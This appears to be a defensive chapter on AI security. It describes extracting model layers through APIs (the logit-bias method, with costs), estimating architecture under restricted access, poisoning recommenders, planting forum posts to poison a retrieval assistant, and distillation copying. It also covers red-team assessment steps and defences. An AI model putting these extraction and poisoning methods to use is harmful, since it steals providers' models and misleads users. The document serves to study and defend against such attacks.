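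Rounding errors make every column of a real $Q$ look slightly independent of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop in those amounts. On Pythia-1.4B, the drop came almost exactly at the true width of 2,048. Their estimate was off by at most one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

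The same calculation recovers the layer itself, with one ambiguity. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W\mathbf{h} = (WG)(G^{-1}\mathbf{h})$$

so $W$ and $WG$ can produce identical outputs, and nobody can tell them apart by querying. In the toy case, the first two columns of $Q$ would do as a stand-in for $W$.

No commercial service the researchers knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, the researchers lifted them into the top five beside the model's own first choice, $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities the service then reports for a lifted token $i$ and for $R$, the difference between their original scores is

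$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - y_R) - B$$

Going through the whole vocabulary this way gives every score relative to $R$. With 100,000 tokens, one prompt takes about 25,000 queries.

OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models and confirmed that the widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole layer from ada and babbage for $16 in total. For the other three models, they only estimated the cost of the full attack, to protect the weights.

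| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

Withholding the last two widths may not have kept them secret for long. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

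Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract layers below the last one. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that part of this obstacle is permanent, since no number of queries can recover a parameter that has no effect on the outputs. In a toy network of width 64, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix of the layer below the last could change without altering any output, because the inputs never used them. The inputs to a commercial model are far more varied, so the share of unrecoverable parameters could be much smaller there.

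### Estimating a model's size after the interfaces changed

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers had stopped letting users bias scores and were returning a log-probability only for the token the model produced. The paper's method, NightVision, estimates a model's architecture despite these limits.

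NightVision uses repeated sampling instead of biasing. It sends thousands of odd prompts, such as strings of mixed scripts and symbols, that spread the model's probability across many possible next tokens. It samples the next token for each prompt up to a million times and keeps only the tokens that appeared for every prompt it retains. Their frequencies give a table of log-probabilities with no missing entries, and the table's rank reveals the model's width.

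Response times then give the depth. For long prompts and very short answers, the time $T$ before the model replies is roughly

$$T \approx \beta\, L\, \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the prompt, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the attacker fits on open models. With $d$ already estimated, the attacker times prompts of several lengths and solves for $L$. Width and depth together give a rough count of the parameters.

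The estimated width was off by 23% on average across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, and exactly right for four of them. For the larger models, using about 800 billion tokens each, the depth was off by about 25% and the parameter count by about 65%. Estimating width to within 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The median was around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $1 per million. Ellis and colleagues ran every test on models they hosted themselves, so the timing constants could be quite wrong for a commercial service with unknown hardware. One model family already needed a separate fit in their tests.

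An attacker who wants only a model's approximate size may not need log-probabilities. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) sets a lower limit on a model's size by testing how well it continues famous texts, such as scripture and classic novels. Almost every developer trains on these texts, and a smaller model can memorise less of them.

### What a poisoner can use

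Knowing a model's width or size does little to help an attacker choose what to poison. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked on all four model sizes they tested, so an attacker who had paid for a width estimate would plant much the same documents as one who had not. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks.

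For an image classifier built on a frozen public encoder, the last layer is the part a poisoner least needs to know. Feature collision requires only the encoder, because the victim trains a new last layer. Suciu and colleagues' StingRay attack mostly failed when the attacker did not know most of a malware detector's features. Subliminal learning depends on matching the victim's base model. The feature list, the encoder and the base model are therefore much more useful to a poisoner than the model's width.

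Last-layer extraction can sometimes help identify the base model. If a company fine-tunes an open model but leaves $W$ unchanged, every output is still a weighted sum of the columns of the original $W$, and an outsider can check this against the published weights. Finlayson and colleagues report that a single full output is enough to identify the model it came from. Carlini and colleagues suggest that changes to the last layer, or the lack of them, could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. Both methods require many scores for the same prompt, which current interfaces make hard to get.

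### Copying a recommender and poisoning it

The extraction attacks on language models only copied the model. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) also poisoned the system they copied. A sequential recommender predicts what a user will want next from the order of their earlier choices. The simulated attacker lacks the parameters and training data, but can submit a history of choices and see the top 100 recommendations.

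The attacker begins with a random item, asks for recommendations, picks one, adds it to the history and asks again. The resulting histories resemble real browsing because the choices came from the recommender. The attacker then trains a copy of the recommender to rank the recommended items in the same order as the original and above randomly drawn items.

The researchers allowed 5,000 histories for each copy, counting a whole history as one query but collecting a list at every step. With histories of 200 items for films and 50 for the other datasets, the attacker would see roughly a million lists for films and 250,000 for each of the others. A shop might well notice that many requests from a few accounts.

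Researchers tested model extraction on three recommender designs, using data on film ratings, Steam video games and Amazon beauty products. On average, 57% of the copy's top ten items were also in the original's top ten, compared with 45% when the attacker used random histories. In these tests, the attacker knew the original's design. When the researchers mixed the designs of copies and originals, copies built as NARM, the easiest of the three to train well, agreed with the originals on 60% of items, and those built as BERT4Rec on 47%. An attacker who did not know the original's design could therefore have used NARM with little loss of agreement.

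To poison the recommender, the researchers added fake users equal to 1% of the number of real ones, or 402 accounts for the beauty products. Each fake history alternates an item the attacker wants to promote with items that the copy scores as unlikely companions for it. A recommender retrained on these histories learns to suggest the promoted item in many unrelated situations.

The score is 1 if the promoted item ranks first against 100 random items and 0 if it misses the top ten. For beauty products, the average score rose from 0.066 to 0.240. The table gives the scores for items of medium popularity, averaged over the three designs.

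| Dataset | Agreement between copy and original | Score before poisoning | Score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 67% | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Video games | 70% | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Beauty products | 36% | 0.027 | 0.220 |

The poison worked best on the beauty data, where the copy was least accurate. Real users in that data averaged nine interactions each, compared with 166 in the film data, so the fake histories may have had more influence. Yue and colleagues also designed poison directly on the original model, as a white-box attacker would, and got comparable results. They suggest that the method of generating poison may limit the attack more than the quality of the copy does.

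These results show that extraction followed by poisoning is feasible, but they are weaker evidence that extraction is necessary. A simpler attack, in which fake users alternate the promoted item with random ones, requires no copy of the model. The extraction-based attack outperformed it, though the comparison appears only in a graph. An attacker may also have an easier way to build a surrogate. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) calls heavy querying of the victim impractical and instead trains the surrogate on public user histories.

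Yue and colleagues used the same copies for a second attack, which they call profile pollution. Malware on a victim's device adds items to that person's history, and the recommendations change at once, without retraining. The attack raised the average score on the video games from 0.070 to 0.381. Because it changes only the model's input, it is closer to evasion than to poisoning. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly closer copies, with 76% agreement for NARM on the film data instead of 75%. The paper sometimes describes its follow-on attack as poisoning, but that attack also adds items to a user's history and leaves the model unchanged.

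### Models inside phone apps and operating systems

A developer who puts a model in a phone app gives every user a copy. The model answers faster that way and works without a connection, but anyone who analyses the app may be able to extract it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of mobile apps, found that 41% of those with machine-learning models did not protect them at all. The researchers also recovered the models from 66% of the apps that did use protection, with what they call unsophisticated techniques for watching a program as it runs. Encryption helps little against this, because the app has to decrypt the model in order to use it. If the 66% holds for all protected apps, the share with recoverable models is

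$$0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.66 \approx 0.80$$

or about four in five. The figures are from 2020, and developers may protect their models better now.

An attacker learns much more from a recovered model than from the last layer of a language model. The recovered model contains all the parameters, and the attacker can work out the features from the app, which has to prepare the model's inputs. The attacker can also test the model as often as they like without the developer noticing. Most of the models in the study were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces and bank cards or detecting malware. Extracting a malware detector could give an attacker the feature list, without which StingRay nearly failed. If the router company moved its image encoder into a phone app, a customer could extract the encoder and use it for feature collision.

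The recovered model is only the current version. To poison the next one, the attacker must get data into the developer's training set, which an app doesn't allow unless it sends users' data back for training. The developer may also change the features or the encoder before training the next version.

Apple's NeuralHash had a similar weakness. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a short code designed to stay the same when someone resized or compressed the picture. Within two weeks, a developer reported finding a version of it in iOS software already on people's phones and published instructions for converting it to run on an ordinary computer. Others soon used the converted version to make pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. Apple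 replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It later abandoned the plan.

Those matches were a form of evasion, because the people who made them changed neither the model's training data nor the list of known images. Poisoning would have required getting an entry onto that list, and having the model does not give anyone access to the list. Papernot and colleagues' substitute also led to evasion, and the phone-app study was about theft. Of the extractions described here, only Yue and colleagues' led to an attack on training data.

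### Large-scale copying of model behaviour

An attacker can copy what a model does without recovering any of its parameters, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026 American companies accused Chinese competitors of using distillation to copy their models on a very large scale.

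Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which targeted coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which targeted similar skills and computer vision. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges concerned reasoning, grading answers and politically sensitive questions. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

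OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports. In September, Anthropic named more companies, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator ClawBeat. The summary attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba.

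These figures come from the accusers, who have a commercial interest in the matter. If the figures are roughly right, determined outsiders can get far more query access than most academic attacks assume. NightVision's median of 400 billion tokens would equal the 16 million exchanges if each exchange averaged 25,000 tokens, and the Alibaba operation if each averaged about 2,600. Providers can also reduce this access. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data the copiers collected by around 90% to 99%.

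In February, Anthropic described the copying as a way for the copiers to improve their own models, not as an attempt to poison Claude. Such a copy may also be a poor surrogate for many poisoning attacks, because it can answer much as Claude does while having a different base model and different embeddings.

Distillation may expose the copier to poisoning. A company that trains on answers from another developer's model lets that developer write part of its training data, and the developer could hide a backdoor in the answers it gives to accounts it suspects of copying.

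## Judging and testing how exposed a system is

An operator, unlike an outsider, can attack the system knowing all its secrets, then withhold those secrets and measure how much less effective the attack becomes. The router company could assess its support assistant this way in six steps.

1. List the entry points. For each place where outside data comes in, the company writes down who can add data, how much, what checks the data passes and how soon it takes effect. The assistant's list would include the forum, the help pages, customers' ratings, any photographs kept for training, and the encoder and language model that other developers supplied.
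2. Record what is public. Someone who has not worked on the assistant reads the company's website, code, talks and job advertisements, together with its suppliers' reports, and notes every component they identify.
3. Record what queries can reveal. The same person uses an ordinary customer account to find out whether the assistant searches the forum, whether it lists its sources and which retriever best matches its behaviour.
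4. Choose the attacker assumptions. The company fills in the FAIL dimensions for each entry point and each kind of outsider, adds query access, and attaches numbers, such as three forum accounts and ten posts a week.
5. Test in an isolated copy. False posts on the live forum could mislead customers, so the testers work on a copy with no connection to it. They plant harmless inventions, such as a nickname for a button.
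6. Decide what to withhold and what to harden. The company can withhold details that helped the testers and that no customer needs. It has to harden any entry point where the attack worked without those details.

### Four levels of knowledge

The testers repeat the attack at four levels. Each level adds to what they had before.

| Level | What the testers have | A test through the forum |
|---|---|---|
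| No model knowledge | The posting rules and a target question | Write a post that repeats the question and gives a false answer |
| Public documents only | The notes from step 2 | Design the post on the retriever that the documents point to |
| Surrogate model | Query access to the copy, and a stand-in for the retriever | Identify the retriever as well as possible, then rehearse on the stand-in |
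| Full knowledge | The real retriever, index, settings and defences | Design the post on the system itself |

The testers' access has to stay the same across all the tests, however much they know about the system. If the testers with full knowledge can also edit the help pages, nobody can tell whether knowledge or access produced the better result.

Testers who know more about a system can still use any attack available to those who know less, so the success rate should never drop as knowledge increases. If it does, the testers with more knowledge used a weaker method. In Braun and colleagues' tests on Janus-Pro, for example, the attacker who trained the model did worse than the one who only planted data. A company with such results should record the higher rate for both levels of knowledge.

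Suppose the forum test succeeds in 60% of attempts when testers know nothing about the model, 62% when they have the documents, 78% when they can also query the system and build a surrogate, and 80% when they know everything. The documents add two points, querying and the surrogate add 16, and the company's remaining secrets add two. Secrecy protects little here because testers succeed in most attempts even with no knowledge of the model, so the company has to change how the forum can affect an answer.

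Rates of 5%, 5%, 8% and 70% would mean that the system is safe only while some secret is kept. The testers can find out which one by giving the surrogate team one secret at a time. Suciu and colleagues did the reverse when they hid a malware detector's features. The company then has to ask who knows the secret and how quickly it could be replaced after a leak. Changing a password takes a minute, but changing a retriever means computing new embeddings for every document, and a detector whose feature list has leaked may need a new design.

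A small gap is good news only if all four rates are low.

### What hiding the retriever is worth

The company can estimate how much protection it gets from hiding its retriever. Let $s_1$ be the attack's success rate when the attacker knows the retriever, $s_0$ the rate when the attacker does not, and $p$ the chance that queries identify it. The expected success rate is

$$E = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$$

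and secrecy is worth the difference between $s_1$ and $E$:

$$s_1 - E = (1-p)(s_1 - s_0)$$

In Qian's tests, the planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions with the known retriever and 64.7% on average with five others. If nobody can identify the retriever, secrecy is worth 19.9 points. Garra and colleagues reached the right verdict on the retriever in 83% of their OpenWebUI tests. With that figure for $p$,

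$$E = 0.83 \times 84.6 + 0.17 \times 64.7 = 81.2$$

and secrecy is worth 3.4 points.

This shows the method and is not a forecast. The figures come from different experiments, with different document collections and retrievers, and the 83% includes correct verdicts that the retriever was not on the attacker's list. The success rates also measure whether documents were retrieved, not whether they changed answers. The company should put its own test results into the formula.

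How much secrecy helps depends a lot on the attack. Shao and colleagues' documents, which an attacker designs without knowing the customers' questions, reached the top fifty 69.0% of the time on the right retriever and about 4.5% of the time on four others. Keeping the retriever secret therefore lowers that rate by 64.5 percentage points against someone who cannot identify it, and by about 11 points against someone whose chance of identifying it, $p$, is the same 83%. The full reduction also applies to a forum poster who cannot query the system and finds nothing about the retriever in the company's documents. The company may also be able to lower $p$, for instance by rewriting customers' questions before the search.

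Measuring a small difference takes many trials. With success rates near 80%, 100 questions at each level estimate the gap only to within about 11 percentage points either way. The company would need roughly 1,100 questions at each level to distinguish a gap of 3.4 points from zero. It could usually use fewer if it asked the same questions at both levels.

### How much access outsiders have in practice

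An assessment can also go wrong by assuming a kind of attacker that hardly exists. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry what outsiders could access. Their paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), compares the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs but gave no access to the training data or the model, and 25.1% gave no access at all. Another quarter left at least one of the questions about access blank. Asked how many queries an outsider could send, 36.5% said none, 15.6% said fewer than 100 and 15.6% said there was no limit. Only 13.3% gave a limit of 100 or more, yet in most of the model-stealing studies Grosse and colleagues looked at, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000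 queries.

Published poisoning attacks also assumed that an attacker could alter too much of the training data. Of 16 poisoning studies on computer vision, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training set and the other three altered more. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. But about 17% of those whose data was closed to outsiders had taken more than half of it from public sources, which an attacker can reach. Almost half of all respondents fine-tuned models built by somebody else, so an attacker could also reach their systems by poisoning the original model.

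Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on attackers who can alter less than 10% of the data or send fewer than 100 queries. Several attacks meet the first condition. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, and Qian needed one per question. Hillel and colleagues' rater, who supplied a tenth of the training examples, is less plausible at a company with many customers. A limit of 100 queries would rule out identifying a retriever from answers alone, which takes 190 steered queries, but 20 ordinary questions are enough when the system lists its sources. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on settings that are so easy to change.

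The survey is an imperfect guide to the support assistant. Respondents described their own systems, most worked for companies in Europe or North America, and their answers are three years old. The poisoning figures cover training data, so they would not include a forum that feeds only a search index. Respondents who knew more about security did not give outsiders less access, which suggests that companies set access for other reasons, such as their business model.

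### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many of the strongest attacks calculate their poison from a model's gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and two security companies, criticised the gap between such research and practice. They pointed to abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics. Their material included screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 contest in defeating phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients.

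As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applied this argument to programs that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can neither see such a program's gradients nor query it, and the paper describes blind changes, made with no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack.

Most of this evidence concerns evasion. A phishing page that gets past a filter can be examined afterwards, but a company may never trace a wrong answer to a planted document, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence about poisoning. Operators also want strangers to query a support assistant, unlike an intrusion detector. An attacker who avoids gradients may still search for a good attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could try random changes and keep the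 best, which requires more trials but no gradient calculation.

The argument is a good reason to run the test with no model knowledge first and to give its result the most weight when estimating what ordinary attackers will do. Thomas Germain's article about hot dogs, for example, required no calculation. But the argument doesn't justify skipping the full-knowledge (white-box) test. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and says researchers study them mainly to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences.

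A defence can look effective only because the testers' usual method doesn't work on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences against evasion that made gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. The paper's adapted attacks got past seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. A test of a defence against poisoning could miss the same fault if the testers aren't told how the defence works.

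### Guarantees that assume full knowledge

Even a full-knowledge test shows only what the testers managed to do, and someone cleverer might do more. A proof would remove that doubt. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate the worst result that any attacker could achieve:

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \in \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})} J\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big)$$

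$\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ contains every version of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ that the attacker could produce, for instance by changing up to five labels. $M$ is the training procedure, and $J$ measures the harm, for example by counting errors on a test set. The attacker knows the data, the model, the training settings and even the order of the training examples.

The researchers write the attacker's options, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem and give it to a solver. The solver tracks the harm done by the worst attack it has found and a limit that it has proved no attack can exceed. Suppose it has found an attack that causes 6 errors in 40 test cases and proved that none can cause more than 9. The true worst case is then between 6 and 9 errors, and the company can already rely on 9 as the upper limit. If the solver continues until the two numbers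 are equal, the worst case is known exactly.

The method works only on very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer, at most 10 input features and between 80 and 320 training examples, and gave the solver an hour for each problem. In a test with 100 training examples, the solver found the exact answer only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. With more flips, the limits were still valid but looser. Each guarantee also covers only one starting point and one order of the data, so a company that retrained with a different order would need a new proof. Even a final layer on a frozen image encoder may have 2,048 inputs, far more than any model in these tests.

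Some older methods give weaker guarantees on larger models by changing how the model is built. NIST lists several that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine their answers. Suppose the router company trains 50 classifiers on 50 separate sets of photographs, using a fixed rule to assign each photograph to one set. For a certain picture, 40 classifiers vote "working" and 10 vote "faulty". Each poisoned photograph affects only one classifier, so it can change at most one vote. After 14 poisoned photographs, "working" still wins by at least 26 to 24, whatever the attacker knows. However, each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data and will probably be less accurate.

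### Which defences survive disclosure

Some defences work better than others once an attacker knows about them. In Qian's tests, a reranker cut the share of answers that endorsed the false claim by 10.7 points, and by 6.3 points when the attacker had prepared for it. Using hybrid search with a reranker cut the share by 16.0 points, and by 13.4 against a prepared attacker. For hiding the retriever's name, the effect fell from 19.9 points to 3.4, according to the earlier calculation, which used retrieval rates.

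| Defence | After the attacker learns of it | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data sources | Works almost as well, because knowing that only staff edit the help pages does not provide a staff login | The assistant loses useful forum posts |
| Provenance records (who supplied each item, and when) | Still work if outsiders cannot alter them | A false post can have an accurate record |
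| Limits on feedback | The attacker learns how many accounts to get | Honest customers have less influence too |
| Hybrid search with a reranker | Keeps most of its effect in Qian's test | Slower answers, and many attacks still succeed |
| Less detailed outputs | Identifying the retriever takes more queries but usually still works | Customers cannot check the sources |

Controlling which sources the assistant uses reduces an attacker's leverage, and the attacker can't regain it by learning more about the model. The company could keep the forum as a source but let the assistant use posts only when the help pages have no answer, or only after a member of staff has approved them.

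Limits on feedback work in the same way. Hillel and colleagues' attack used 200 poisoned examples. If the company accepts at most five ratings per customer in each training run, an attacker needs 40 accounts to submit that many. The thousands of accounts in the distillation cases suggest that a determined group could easily open 40 free ones. If the company accepts ratings only from verified buyers, the group would have to buy 40 routers.

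Hybrid search and reranking resist poisoning fairly well because a planted document has to score highly under several methods while still reading naturally. Designing a document with both in mind took Qian 51 minutes, up from 15. Larger rerankers resisted better still. Without preparation by the attacker, the document reached the top ten for 73.2% of questions with the smallest reranker and 68.4% with the largest. Qian did not test whether an attacker could prepare for the larger ones.

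Qian also tried a stronger defence, in which the language model answers from each retrieved passage separately and the majority answer wins. With five passages, the attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2%, but answers took five times as long. With ten, it fell to 31.4%, and answers took ten times as long. Adding hybrid search and a reranker lowered the success rate to 25.6% with five passages and 21.3% with ten. The last figure equals the rate that the judge recorded for documents containing no false claim, so the attack may have had little real effect left. However, Qian planted only one document per question. An attacker who got three posts into the top five could win the vote, and one who knew about the vote would have reason to try.

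Showing less output protects a system mainly by making an attacker's attempts to identify the retriever slower and easier to notice. But if customers use the listed sources to catch wrong answers, hiding those sources can help the poisoner. Garra and colleagues advise designers to defend against the attacks that knowing the retriever makes possible.

### What NIST advises

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) recommends different measures for different kinds of poisoning. For availability poisoning, NIST notes that stopping the poison before training is better than waiting for accuracy to drop. One method it describes leaves out any training example that lowers accuracy when added. This method would probably miss a backdoor like Chen and colleagues', which hardly changed accuracy on ordinary faces.

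NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It suggests controlling access to the training data, cleaning and checking it, and keeping records that show where each dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. It also mentions differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the model but may reduce its accuracy.

To find a backdoor, operators can search the data for unusual examples, try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the finished model. NIST reports that searching the data works better when the attacker has poisoned a lot of it, and that methods for reconstructing triggers generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. Researchers developed most of these defences for image classifiers. NIST also warns that operators adopt many defences because they seem to work, without proof that they do, and that new attacks may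 defeat them.

Filters missed most of Qian's poisoned documents. A check for improbable text caught 94.2% of the documents from an older attack but only 8.7% of Qian's, and two trained detectors caught about a third. Ten people with research experience in language processing flagged 14.7% of Qian's documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine ones. Moderators who relied on what looks odd would let most such posts through. They would do better to check the claims, at least for questions where a wrong answer could damage a router or hurt somebody.

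### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in an assessment leave a sign in the test report.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Measuring success on the surrogate | The report does not say which model the attack fooled. Suciu and colleagues' attack fooled the surrogate 79% of the time and the real detector 3% of the time. |
| Counting success too generously | The false answer appears somewhere in the output, even if the assistant goes on to reject it. |
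| Leaving out an unpoisoned comparison | The clean system already "fails" the test. Lee and colleagues' clean code model passed more than half of the vulnerable code. |
| Measuring poison only as a share of the data | The system seems safer whenever the company adds clean data, although the same number of poisoned documents would still work. |
| Testing a simplified copy | Results change when the testers switch on query rewriting, chunking or the real training settings. |
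| Testing a defence only on people who don't know about it | The report gives one success rate for the defence instead of two. |
| Using "black-box" as the whole description of the attacker | Two readers disagree about whether the attacker could query the system or knew its features. |
| Treating one failed attack as proof of safety | The report describes a single method, or too few attempts to rule out a high success rate. |
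| Keeping an old result | The test is older than the current retriever, the current training method or the latest document that describes them. |
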